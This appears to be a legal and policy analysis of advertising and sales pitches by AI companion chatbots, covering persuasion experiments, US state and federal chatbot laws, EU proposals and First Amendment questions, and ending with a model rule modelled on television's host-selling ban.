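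In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Those who were warned about this trusted the chatbot slightly less and were less inclined to use it again, but the warning had limited effect on how far they accepted its advice. Personal dilemmas are much closer than government policy to what people discuss with companions, so this result is a reason to be cautious about relying on labels.

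### Persuasion by a stranger

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The comparison matters because chatbots would pose no special problem if adults were just as bad at resisting any skilled persuader. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had text conversations with an AI or a human persuader. The humans included the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

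The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for changing minds. They moved people's views by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI moved views by 4.6 points more. The AI wrote almost instantly and averaged 294 words a reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters the researchers had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how much the conversation changed people's views, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

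In the last experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had spent seven years collecting for the charity Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. Donating is closer to buying than changing an opinion is, though people may give away a bonus more freely than their own wages. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

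The AI achieved this with people who had no attachment to it, mostly by giving them a lot of information quickly. If adults need protection because they cannot resist a persuasive chatbot, they need it from Amazon's shopping assistant as well as from Mia. A rule limited to companions therefore needs evidence that attachment adds to the effect.

### Eight weeks of hidden steering

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss an assigned subject, so they learn little about what happens when users choose what to talk about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered voters in three states a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government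 payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end of the eight weeks some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

Hidden steering shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, hidden steering had a small effect, about a tenth of the open conversation's.

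The hidden persuasion had few chances to work. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to influence never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among people who did receive the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The hidden chatbot typically devoted 54 words of a conversation to basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

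Velez and colleagues therefore compared a hidden, passing remark with an open, sustained argument. The hidden persuasion was probably weaker because a chatbot has to hold back to avoid suspicion. The e-book experiment fits this explanation, because the chatbot that hid its aim sold fewer sponsored books than the one that did not try to hide it. Hiding the motive does not necessarily weaken the argument itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found roughly the opposite, since revealing the motive halved the effect of the same chatbot.

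In politics, a rule against only hidden persuasion would leave open persuasion lawful, even though open persuasion is stronger. Participants in the open conversation were far more likely than others to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still changed their views. A rule modelled on the ban on host selling would apply with or without disclosure.

Companies also have a commercial reason not to steer users covertly, though it looks weak. People whose chatbot had steered them found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it than other participants were, but they used it about as much during the experiment.

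### Why shopping may differ

Hidden selling could succeed more often than hidden political persuasion. Velez and colleagues had one subject to promote and had to wait for it to come up, but a company with thousands of sponsors could find a product to suit almost any conversation. A man who sleeps badly, for example, will bring up the subject himself and may welcome a suggestion.

Influence also doesn't have to last as long to make a sale as to change an election, where a new opinion must survive until polling day. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's average effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. A purchase can take a few seconds, and a subscription may then renew every month without further persuasion. Even a very small effect could bring in a lot of money. If 1% of a million users subscribed to the $12 sleep app, its maker would receive $120,000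 a month.

People are more careful, however, when they spend money. They can compare prices, read reviews and cancel, while a participant who changes an answer about basic income gives up nothing. The share of people who chose a sponsored book is therefore a poor guide to how many would pay for an app. It is better evidence about which app they would choose once they had decided to buy one, and that choice is worth a lot to competing advertisers.

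### Whether attachment adds to persuasion

Surveys commonly find that adults who feel closest to an influencer they follow are the most willing to buy what that person recommends. This is weak evidence that attachment causes buying, because someone who shares an influencer's taste is likely both to follow that person and to want the same products. Stated intentions are also a poor substitute for data on purchases. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, but their own persuaders were all strangers to the people they wrote to.

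The best evidence that a company can create attachment to an AI comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to increase or decrease relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing feelings and showing interest in the user.

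People with the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their desire for future AI companionship was higher by a similar amount. These effects were strongest when the AI sought a relationship moderately, since the most effusive version put people off. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Some participants increasingly wanted to continue even as they enjoyed the conversations less.

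This appears to be the trial Goutbeek cites as evidence that frequent use leaves people wanting more. The evidence on frequency is weaker than the evidence on warmth, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a month of use or a single conversation.

The trial did not measure whether people bought anything. Its closest measure was reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it. Relationship-seeking raised reliance by only 2.7 points, while talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions as no more helpful than the cold ones, so they did not simply mistake friendliness for usefulness. If reliance leads to sales, the subject of the conversation may matter more than the persona's manner. A rule that applied only to affectionate personas would then miss a plain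 assistant that people use to talk through a divorce.

Friendliness alone can make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 British adults about a budget that experts recommended for an imaginary city's flood barriers. An AI then argued against the experts in either a neutral or a warm style, with or without references to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The neutral style without personal references reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding only warmth or only personal references weakened the effect, and adding both roughly restored it. None of these variations detectably changed participants' decisions about the budget. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved it rejected it after talking to the AI.

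"Warmth" in that experiment meant greetings, praise and emojis from a chatbot people had just met, so the experiment did not test a companion someone had confided in for a year. Other results on style are mixed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an outgoing AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. That is a reason to worry about letting companions sell investments, but people can trust an adviser without buying what it recommends.

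Studies of longer use have not settled the question either. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people ask chatbots for advice daily for five days and found that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information. In the eight-week political experiment, hidden steering had a larger estimated effect on participants who had trusted the chatbot beforehand, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The farewell experiment was too short to test the effect of a relationship with a chatbot.

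Companies can increase people's attachment to a chatbot by changing how it behaves, and chatbots can change what people choose. Whether attachment makes people buy more is still unknown. No published trial appears to have let a long-term companion sell to its users.

### A trial that would test it

Researchers could pay adults to talk most evenings for three months to a companion whose persona they had chosen, and measure their attachment to it during that time. The companion would then recommend a paid product related to something the participant had mentioned, such as the sleep app. A random half of participants would get the recommendation from their own persona, and the rest from a new persona with access to the same record of past conversations. Without that shared record, the familiar persona might sell more just because it had more information about the participant.

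Within each half, some people would get no disclosure, and others would learn that the maker was paying and that the persona had been instructed to sell. A separate control group would get no recommendation, to show how many people would buy the app anyway.

Participants should spend money they already regard as their own. The researchers could pay them weeks before offering the sponsored app at its normal price, alongside a cheaper one with better independent reviews. They would record who bought the sponsored app, who passed over the better-reviewed one, and who was still subscribing two months later. After explaining the experiment, they would offer refunds and count how many people took them.

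If the familiar persona sold no more than the new one, attachment would be a poor reason for a special rule, and lawmakers could treat companions like other chatbots that sell. If the familiar persona sold more only when people did not know about the payment, full disclosure would probably be enough. If it still sold more after disclosure, and people more often bought the worse app or later asked for refunds, that would be strong evidence for banning personas from selling to adults.

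If 20% of people bought from the new persona and 26% from their own, such a trial would need about 1,500 participants, besides the control group, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need about 6,000 to detect whether disclosure was six percentage points less effective for people's own personas. That is more people than Kirk and colleagues recruited, but fewer than took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

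People paid to talk to a companion for three months may become less attached to it than people who have used one by choice for years, and the two groups may have been different to begin with. If a company agreed, researchers could repeat the final stage with its existing users, taking particular care with anyone in distress. The company could also run that stage itself within days, since it already controls what every persona recommends, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

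## Laws and proposals on advertising by chatbots

American states have passed many chatbot laws since 2025, but most deal with suicide, sexual content and users who mistake a chatbot for a person. Utah has the most detailed rules on advertising. They protect adults as well as children, but cover only chatbots that offer something like therapy. Washington has banned one narrow kind of sales pitch to minors. Neither state generally bans chatbot personas from selling.

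### Utah's law on mental-health chatbots

Utah's HB 452 took effect on 7 May 2025. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental-health chatbot as one that holds conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist, if its supplier presents it as able to help with mental health conditions or a reasonable person would believe that it can. A companion sold purely as a friend may fall outside this definition, even if a user treats it as a therapist.

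A mental-health chatbot may advertise a specific product in conversation only if it clearly identifies the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business deal. The supplier also may not use what the user says to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise, or how the chatbot presents it.

If Mia counts as a mental-health chatbot and the man tells her that he sleeps badly, she may not respond with a paid recommendation for a sleep app, even a fully disclosed one, because the company would be using his words to choose the product. She could recommend the same app, with a label, if the company had scheduled that advertisement for all its users in advance. Utah's law therefore restricts the seller's use of what the user says but lets the trusted persona do the selling. The host-selling policy does roughly the opposite, since it bars the character from selling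 but does not restrict the use of data.

The law has two notable exceptions. A supplier may use a person's input to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, so it could offer a subscription just after a user has described a panic attack, though the wording seems to forbid tailoring the offer to the attack. The advertising rules also do not stop a chatbot from recommending a licensed professional, even by name. Utah presumably wanted chatbots to send people to proper care, but read literally, this exception would let a therapist pay for referrals without disclosure.

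Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the law and can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation. It can also ask a court to order the company to give up the money it made. The chapter gives users no right to sue. It also doesn't define what counts as a single violation, which could matter as much as it did in the Hot Wheels cases. A thousand unlawful recommendations could bring fines of up to $2.5 million if each one counts, but no more than $2,500 if the violation is the one faulty instruction to the chatbot that caused them.

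### State laws on companions

California passed SB 243, the best-known law on AI companions, in October 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, to report on it each year, and to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Figueroa points out that the law does not cover conversational advertising. An earlier version would have required companies to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this before passing the bill. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) warns companies that complying with California's law is not enough in Washington or Oregon, which both restrict manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged.

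California has considered going further. In 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have banned companion chatbots for users under 18. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, lists two later bills against manipulative features, AB 2023 and SB 1119. Each had passed one chamber by June 2026. The state Senate had also passed SB 867, a moratorium on companion chatbots in toys, which would prevent these toys from advertising to children by keeping them off the market.

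Other states have mostly followed California's pattern. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that enacted companion laws in the first half of 2026, though it names only eleven, including California. All the laws require reminders that the user is talking to an AI and a procedure for users in crisis. None of the common requirements covers advertising.

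The law closest to the subject is the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which passed both chambers by large majorities and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company that knows a user is under 18, or aims its companion at minors, must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. These techniques include asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

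This wording covers very little selling. It restricts the emotional framing of a purchase but lets the company charge for the relationship itself. A persona could not tell a 15-year-old, "If you don't get Premium, we can't stay close." But it could probably say that Premium has some lovely new outfits, or recommend a sponsor's sleep app, because neither pitch threatens the relationship. An ordinary notice that the free hours have run out would probably also be lawful, even though the child has to pay to keep talking.

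Washington is stricter about appeals to keep using the service. A companion may not simulate distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the service less or delete the account. This would stop the needy replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on several apps. The most effective reply in their experiment hinted at "one more thing" without expressing distress, so a regulator would have to rely on a separate item about statements designed to discourage breaks.

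Breaking the law also violates Washington's Consumer Protection Act, so both the state attorney general and private individuals can sue, as the law firm Hunton notes. Private claims under that act require an injury to "business or property". A family whose child had spent $200 to keep a companion would have a much clearer claim than one whose child was only upset, so parents may find the clause on purchases easier to use than the clauses on emotional harm.

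Colorado's HB 26-1263, signed on 29 May 2026, takes effect on the same day as Washington's law. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), companies must estimate users' ages and may not give known minors "points or rewards to encourage engagement". They must also take technically feasible measures to stop their chatbots from making statements that simulate emotional dependence. They must report each year to the attorney general's office, but only on how they handle users who mention suicide or self-harm.

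An earlier text, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026), banned rewards only "at unpredictable intervals", a limit that the official summary of the final act does not repeat. The earlier wording would ban a surprise gift but allow a badge for every seventh day of chatting. Both versions concern the rewards a company gives to keep a child talking, and neither addresses what a persona asks a child to buy.

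### Bills in Congress and China's draft rules

Three federal bills approach advertising in different ways. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, D.C., that opposes most such restrictions, gives the most thorough account of them. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, introduced in March 2026, would ban all advertising on chatbots. Markey is concerned that companies could weave advertisements into replies or train a model to steer users towards certain products. His bill would prohibit both the labelled box and Mia's pitch, making it much stricter than the television rule.

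The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would ban targeted advertising but not other advertising. A chatbot bear that recommended the same cereal to every child would apparently comply, as long as the company had not used data about the child to choose it. The bill would also require family accounts for children under 13 and let parents switch off rewards and notifications.

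The KIDS Act, which passed the House in June 2026, has made the most progress. It combines several bills, including one that would require online services to design their features to prevent harm to minors. Another covers chatbots but exempts shopping assistants on retail sites. ITIF describes no provision in the act on advertising by chatbots. The general duty to prevent harm might cover a particularly manipulative sales pitch, but a company could reasonably argue that buying a sleep app doesn't harm a teenager.

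A Senate committee has also unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and so make a separate rule on selling to minors largely unnecessary. In August 2026 ITIF still described all these measures as bills. Any bill not enacted by the time the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Measure | Whom it protects | Limit on selling | Status |
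|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | All users of mental-health chatbots | Labels required; no advertising based on what the user says | In force since May 2025 |
| California SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for minors | None | In force since January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | All users, with extra rules for minors | No purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship (minors) | In force from January 2027 |
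| Colorado HB 26-1263 | All users, with extra rules for minors | None, but no rewards for engagement (minors) | In force from January 2027 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Young users | No advertising | Introduced March 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Children | No targeted advertising | Introduced April 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Minors | None specific to chatbots | Passed the House June 2026 |

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, took a broader approach in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft prohibited companies from using "emotional traps" to lead users of any age into unreasonable decisions. It also required controls that let parents block a child's spending, and it barred companions from obstructing users who wanted to leave. The ban on emotional traps could cover both a sales pitch and a tearful farewell without defining advertising. But the regulator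 would have to decide which decisions are unreasonable, and it does not seem unreasonable for a man who sleeps badly to buy a $12 sleep app.

### The FTC staff's advice on attachment

*Succor Borne Every Minute*, a 2024 blog post by Atleson, a lawyer in the FTC's advertising division, is the American document that best expresses how the reason based on trust applies to adults. Atleson informally advised companies to make clear which content in a chat is paid, as Utah later required of mental-health chatbots. He also told them not to manipulate people through the attachments they form with a bot, for example by getting them to pay for more services or "steering them to affiliated businesses".

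Atleson gave these as two separate pieces of advice, so in his view a label would not necessarily excuse a company that exploited attachment. He applied the second to cancellations too, writing that a bot should not plead to be kept on, as the computer HAL 9000 does in the film *2001*. His advice therefore covers a persona's promotion of its own upgrades and its appeals to users not to cancel, which a rule copied from host selling would largely miss. However, he did not define manipulation. Mentioning a subscription once in a year of conversation is surely different from begging for it every night, but a company cannot tell from the post where the limit lies.

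The FTC has probably removed the post from its website. Common Dreams quotes a *Wired* report that in March 2025 the agency took down four years of business guidance posts, including advice on AI. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reports that the FTC removed at least three AI-related posts by the staff of its former chair, Lina Khan. A copy of Atleson's post survives on a New York University website. Removing the post would not change the law, because it only gave a staff member's view of how the ban on unfair or deceptive practices applies to chatbots. The ban is still in force, so a future FTC could bring a case on the same theory, but it could not cite the post as a binding rule.

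The present FTC seems unlikely to bring such a case. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit sees the agency's reversal of an earlier AI case as a sign of regulatory restraint, and notes that Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, warned in 2024 against strangling AI "in its cradle". Atleson mentioned a rule that would have made subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start. The FTC adopted it later in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required procedural step.

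### Figueroa's case for dialogue without advertising

Figueroa would fill the gap in California's law with an amendment to keep advertising out of a chatbot's dialogue and out of anything attributed to its persona. He relies mainly on Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers misleading omissions. Under that article, a company misleads consumers, even if everything it says about the product is true, when it hides its commercial intent and this is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In Figueroa's example, a user confesses low self-esteem to a chatbot, which recommends a beauty product in the same sympathetic tone.

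This is a convincing argument against secret advertising, but labeling the ads would largely address the problem, so the argument does not justify the wider ban. In his summary, Figueroa asks for a ban on "undisclosed" promotional content, but his proposed amendment would exclude advertising from the dialogue whether or not the company disclosed it.

The same directive contains a better basis for the wider ban. Articles 8 and 9 prohibit aggressive practices, including undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure. Disclosure does not excuse such practices. The directive also bans outright the claim that a trader's job or livelihood is in danger unless the consumer buys, which is similar to a persona's claim that it will disappear unless the user subscribes. A regulator would still have to show that a company has power over an attached user and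 that a friendly suggestion amounts to pressure. It would be hard to show that one mild remark about a sleep app amounts to pressure.

The Joe Camel case offers less support. In its 1997 complaint, the FTC argued mainly that the campaign had led many minors to smoke and so harmed their health, though Figueroa sees the complaint as an objection to cigarette advertising disguised as children's entertainment. The FTC dropped the case in 1999, after a settlement between the states and the tobacco companies had banned cartoon characters from cigarette advertising, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument. A company could also easily distinguish a sleep app from an addictive product that children may not legally buy.

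For the United States, Figueroa suggests that the FTC use its power to write rules against specific unfair or deceptive practices. He thinks this has mattered more since 2021, when the Supreme Court took away one of the agency's main ways of recovering money for consumers. In Europe, he prefers consumer law to the EU's AI Act, whose ban on manipulation depends largely on a company's intent. Goutbeek sees another obstacle, which is that the ban requires significant harm, and being persuaded to buy another brand is not in itself harmful.

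### Goutbeek's two options for the EU

Goutbeek wants the EU to deal with the problem in its planned Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to address deceptive and addictive design. His preferred option would restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. To carry advertisements, a company would have to show that its product neither responds to therapeutic concerns nor simulates empathy.

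This option would probably end advertising on ChatGPT in Europe, where more than 100 million people use it. OpenAI already keeps advertisements out of conversations about mental health, but under this option the whole product would have to avoid such conversations or give up its advertising. Any popular general chatbot will probably respond sympathetically to a sad user at some point. Unlike a ban on Mia's pitch, the option would remove the incentive to prolong conversations and collect confidences for advertisers, but it would also burden everyone who uses the free service for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

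Goutbeek's fallback is to ban paid influence inside AI-generated replies. This is close to a host-selling rule, since it allows ads in a separate box but stops the chatbot that users trust from doing the selling. The ban would apply whatever the user was talking about, so nobody would have to decide whether a conversation was emotional. Goutbeek argues that the EU should act before companies earn revenue from the practice and defend it. Amazon's sponsored replies have already weakened that argument for shopping assistants, but it still holds for the chatbots people confide in.

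Neither option would limit a persona that sells its own subscription or pleads with a user to stay. Goutbeek separately proposes a duty of care that would ban guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye. It would also require companies to let users take their data to a rival and to plan for a companion's shutdown. These measures might protect attached customers from a price increase better than any advertising rule, since they could leave without losing the record of years of conversation.

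In April 2026 Goutbeek expected the act in the second half of the year. It is not yet law. After the European Commission publishes a proposal, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a text, which normally takes well over a year. Until then, European regulators have to rely on existing consumer law, which forbids misleading and aggressive practices. The Commission's review found that this law was not clear or effective enough against manipulative design online, and estimated that illegal online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year.

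### Free access and disclosure

ITIF objects to advertising bans mainly because advertisements pay for free services. If companies lose that income, they may offer children fewer free or cheap chatbots, which would affect poorer families most. ITIF also argues that critics misunderstand targeted advertising, because in most cases companies sell the chance to show an advertisement to a particular kind of person, not the user's personal details.

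Goutbeek answers the point about access with a dilemma. If AI therapy works, companies should have it tested and approved as a medical device, and patients should get it through the health system. If it does not work, nobody suffers an injustice by having to pay for it. This is too simple, because most people who talk to a companion are not looking for treatment, and a lonely man may reasonably value an hour of pleasant conversation that no health service would prescribe. Goutbeek himself cites evidence that companions can reduce loneliness, at least briefly.

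The objection applies mainly to the widest bans. Markey's bill and Goutbeek's preferred option would take away all advertising income. A rule that only stopped the persona from selling would still let companies show labelled advertisements next to the chat, and OpenAI already earns a great deal from advertisements kept separate from ChatGPT's replies. Such a rule might still cost companies money, since paid recommendations in a trusted voice could earn more than labelled advertisements. But a company that says it cannot offer a free service without such recommendations is admitting that it expects to earn a lot from users' trust in the persona.

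ITIF would rather require chatbots to disclose paid content, as influencers and search engines already must. It praises Utah's HB 452 as a more targeted approach than the federal bills. Disclosure leaves the choice to the user and is much easier to defend in court. A ban would remove a recommendation that might have been useful to someone who wants advice about sleep and doesn't mind who pays for it.

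But ITIF undermines its own case. Elsewhere in the report it rejects warning labels on chatbots because most users ignore them, and because children and many adults do not always understand them. It does not explain why the word "sponsored" would work better. The experiments on adults give some reason to think a full account of who is paying and what the persona has been told to do would be more effective, though even that left half of a chatbot's influence in place. ITIF also argues against bans on targeted advertising but praises Utah's law, which forbids suppliers to target advertisements based on what a user has typed.

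ITIF discusses characters that children love, including Elmo, but it treats their use as a copyright problem. It wants owners to be able to stop others from using their characters in harmful chatbots. That power would not prevent host selling, which usually happens with the owner's permission. If the company that owns a cartoon bear licenses him to a chatbot maker and shares the proceeds from the cereal he recommends, no one has infringed its copyright.

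### Defining a companion

A rule for AI companions must define them, and each available definition has problems. Washington's definition covers any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. MultiState reports that in several other states, a chatbot meets the definition only if it also asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings or personal life. This requirement separates Replika from a bank's help desk, but a company could avoid the law by having its persona wait for the user to raise these subjects.

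Most of the state laws exempt customer service and commerce tools, and many also exempt virtual assistants. Washington's exemption for smart speakers applies only if the device neither sustains a relationship nor gives replies likely to stir emotions. ITIF approves of exemptions for retail chatbots but complains that an early version of another federal bill, the CHAT Act, would have treated Siri and ChatGPT as companions. A July 2026 revision sorts chatbots into tiers instead.

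The exemptions for commerce tools make sense in laws about suicide and romantic role-play, since few people fall in love with a shopping chatbot. They work less well for a rule on advertising, because they exempt the chatbots most likely to advertise. A company could also add a "shopping assistant" to its companion app, give it the companion's memory and a similar voice, and claim the exemption. But a law with no exemption would go too far, because it would forbid a shop's assistant to recommend the shop's own products.

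Colorado avoids much of this difficulty by regulating any publicly available AI service that primarily simulates human conversation. Goutbeek's fallback avoids it by prohibiting a practice regardless of the chatbot's purpose. A regulator would then only have to ask whether somebody paid to influence the reply, which a company can answer from its records of contracts and instructions.

### The First Amendment

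American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024 over the suicide of her teenage son, who had grown attached to one of its personas. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the persona's words because users have a right to receive them. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, but accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. The parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, so the case will probably never resolve the question.

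*Garcia* is therefore weak support for the view that lawmakers may regulate personas as ordinary products. One trial judge declined to decide the question early in one case, and other judges need not follow her. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a serious argument on the other side when the FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026 on the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. EFF (2026) argued that developers make subjective choices at every stage of building a model, so the government could not order them to restore a neutral version, because none exists. If those choices are expression, a rule about what a persona may say restricts somebody's speech.

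A sales pitch would in any case get less protection than most speech. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Central Hudson* in 1980, the government may ban commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something illegal. Restrictions on other commercial speech must directly advance a substantial government interest without going much further than necessary. The government can require factual disclosures more easily, particularly to prevent deception.

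Under this test, a state could almost certainly forbid Mia to present a paid recommendation as her own friendly advice, because that is misleading. It should also be able to require her to disclose the payment. A ban that applies even after full disclosure would be harder to defend, especially since AI companies have no broadcast licence that could help justify it. The state would have to show that attachment makes people buy things against their interests even when they know about the payment. Nobody has yet tested this directly, and a judge would probably ask why the state had not tried disclosure first.

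The state could reasonably argue that the ban restricts little speech. The sleep app's maker could still advertise to the same man, in the same words, in a box beside the chat, so the ban would keep no information from him. It would only stop the company from delivering the message through Mia. However, courts are suspicious of laws that single out particular speakers. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using data on doctors' prescriptions for marketing but let others use the data for other purposes.

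*Sorrell* is also a problem for Utah's ban on using what people tell a chatbot to choose advertisements, because the ban restricts data based on its use in marketing. Utah has a stronger privacy argument than Vermont had, since the information comes from something like a therapy session and the state also forbids suppliers from selling or sharing it. But the exception for the supplier's own advertisements weakens that argument, because it is hard to see why a supplier may use information to decide when to sell its own subscription if that information is too private to help sell another company's sleep app.

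Lawmakers have more freedom to protect children, though recent rulings are mixed. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. It reasoned that children have no right to see such material, which is not true of advertisements for cereal or sleep apps. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. In September 2025 a federal appeals court was more receptive to a law about design, refusing to block most of California's limits on personalised social media feeds for minors.

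A ban on selling to children through a persona has better prospects in court than any one of these rulings might suggest. It restricts advertising, which gets less legal protection than a video game, and lawmakers can support it with experiments in which host selling confused children as old as eight. A state would find the same ban harder to justify for 16-year-olds, because no comparable evidence covers that age. The ban might also affect adults if a company that could not tell users' ages stopped selling through personas to everyone.

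A chatbot's pleas for a user to stay raise a harder constitutional question than its sales pitches. A persona that asks for $12 is plainly proposing a purchase, so the weaker protection for commercial speech applies. "I'll miss you" may make the company money, but it offers nothing for sale, and a court might protect it as fully as dialogue in a novel or a game. A state could argue that it is regulating how a product behaves when a customer tries to leave. If courts rejected that argument, Washington's ban on simulated loneliness would be more vulnerable to being struck down than its clause on purchases, even though the ban addresses a practice that is already common.

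## A host-selling rule for AI companions, tried on examples

The argument for copying the television rule has six premises:

1. The audience cannot tell the sales pitch from the relationship.
2. The audience trusts the character.
3. A label does not cure either problem.
4. A company can separate the character from the sales message.
5. A regulator can detect breaches.
6. The state has the authority to impose the rule.

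Confusion and trust are separate reasons for a rule, and the argument needs only one of them. It also needs the premise that a label is not enough, because otherwise lawmakers could require one and still let the persona sell. The remaining premises concern whether a ban could work in practice and survive a legal challenge.

| Premise | Children watching television | Minors using companions | Adults using companions |
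|---|---|---|---|
| They cannot tell pitch from relationship | Mostly true. Host selling confused children as old as 8 in Kunkel's experiment. | Probably true of young children, since a toy sells in the voice it uses for play. Doubtful for older teenagers. | Often true of unlabelled pitches. About half of the adults shown a "Sponsored" link by Tang and colleagues missed it. |
| They trust the character | Plausible. Kunkel's results fit this, but he did not measure trust. | Likely for those who use a companion as a friend. Nobody has measured the effect on purchases. | True of some. Whether trust makes them buy more is unknown. |
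| A label does not cure this | Mostly true. Many children recognised a commercial without knowing its purpose. | Probably true of young children. Unknown for teenagers. | Partly true. Full disclosure halved a chatbot's influence in one experiment. |
| Character and message can be separated | True. The advertiser can hire another actor. | True of outside products, but not of the persona's own subscription. | The same as for minors. |
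| Breaches can be detected | True. Everyone receives the same public broadcast. | Doubtful. Chats are private, and each one is different. | Doubtful, for the same reason. |
| The state has authority | True. Stations need licences. | Probably true for young children, less certain for 16-year-olds. | Uncertain once the company discloses the payment. |

The evidence is thinnest for minors using companions, because studies of host selling have tested children watching cartoons, while studies of persuasive chatbots have tested adults. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) documents emotional and relational harms among adults and minors but finds little scientific evidence on how minors use chatbots. "Minors" includes a six-year-old with a talking bear and a 17-year-old with a romantic companion. The case for a ban is much stronger for the six-year-old,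 who resembles the children in Kunkel's experiment and probably doesn't know what an advertisement is for.

For adults, the argument is weakest on labels, because fully disclosing who is paying seems to help them a good deal. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Why simple bot transparency won't protect users from AI companion*, telling people that a chatbot is artificial can make them trust it more and confide in it more, particularly if they are socially anxious. A notice about payment might not have the same effect, but lawmakers should test one on users who are attached to their companions before relying on it.

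### A model rule

A model rule could prohibit a company from letting a persona promote paid products in its own voice, even if the promotion is labeled as advertising. A product is "paid" if the company, or anyone else with a financial stake in the persona, earns money from the promotion or from a resulting sale. A persona's "own voice" includes its name, face and writing style. To "promote" means to recommend, praise or urge, so the persona may still answer a factual question about a price.

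Like the FCC's policy, this rule depends on what the character does, so a regulator would not have to prove anything about the user. It should also cover general assistants, because many people confide in them. The Virginia study found it "not meaningful from a policy standpoint" to treat AI companions as a separate kind of chatbot. The rule would need an exception for a shop's assistant that only sells the shop's own goods.

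### When the character is always present

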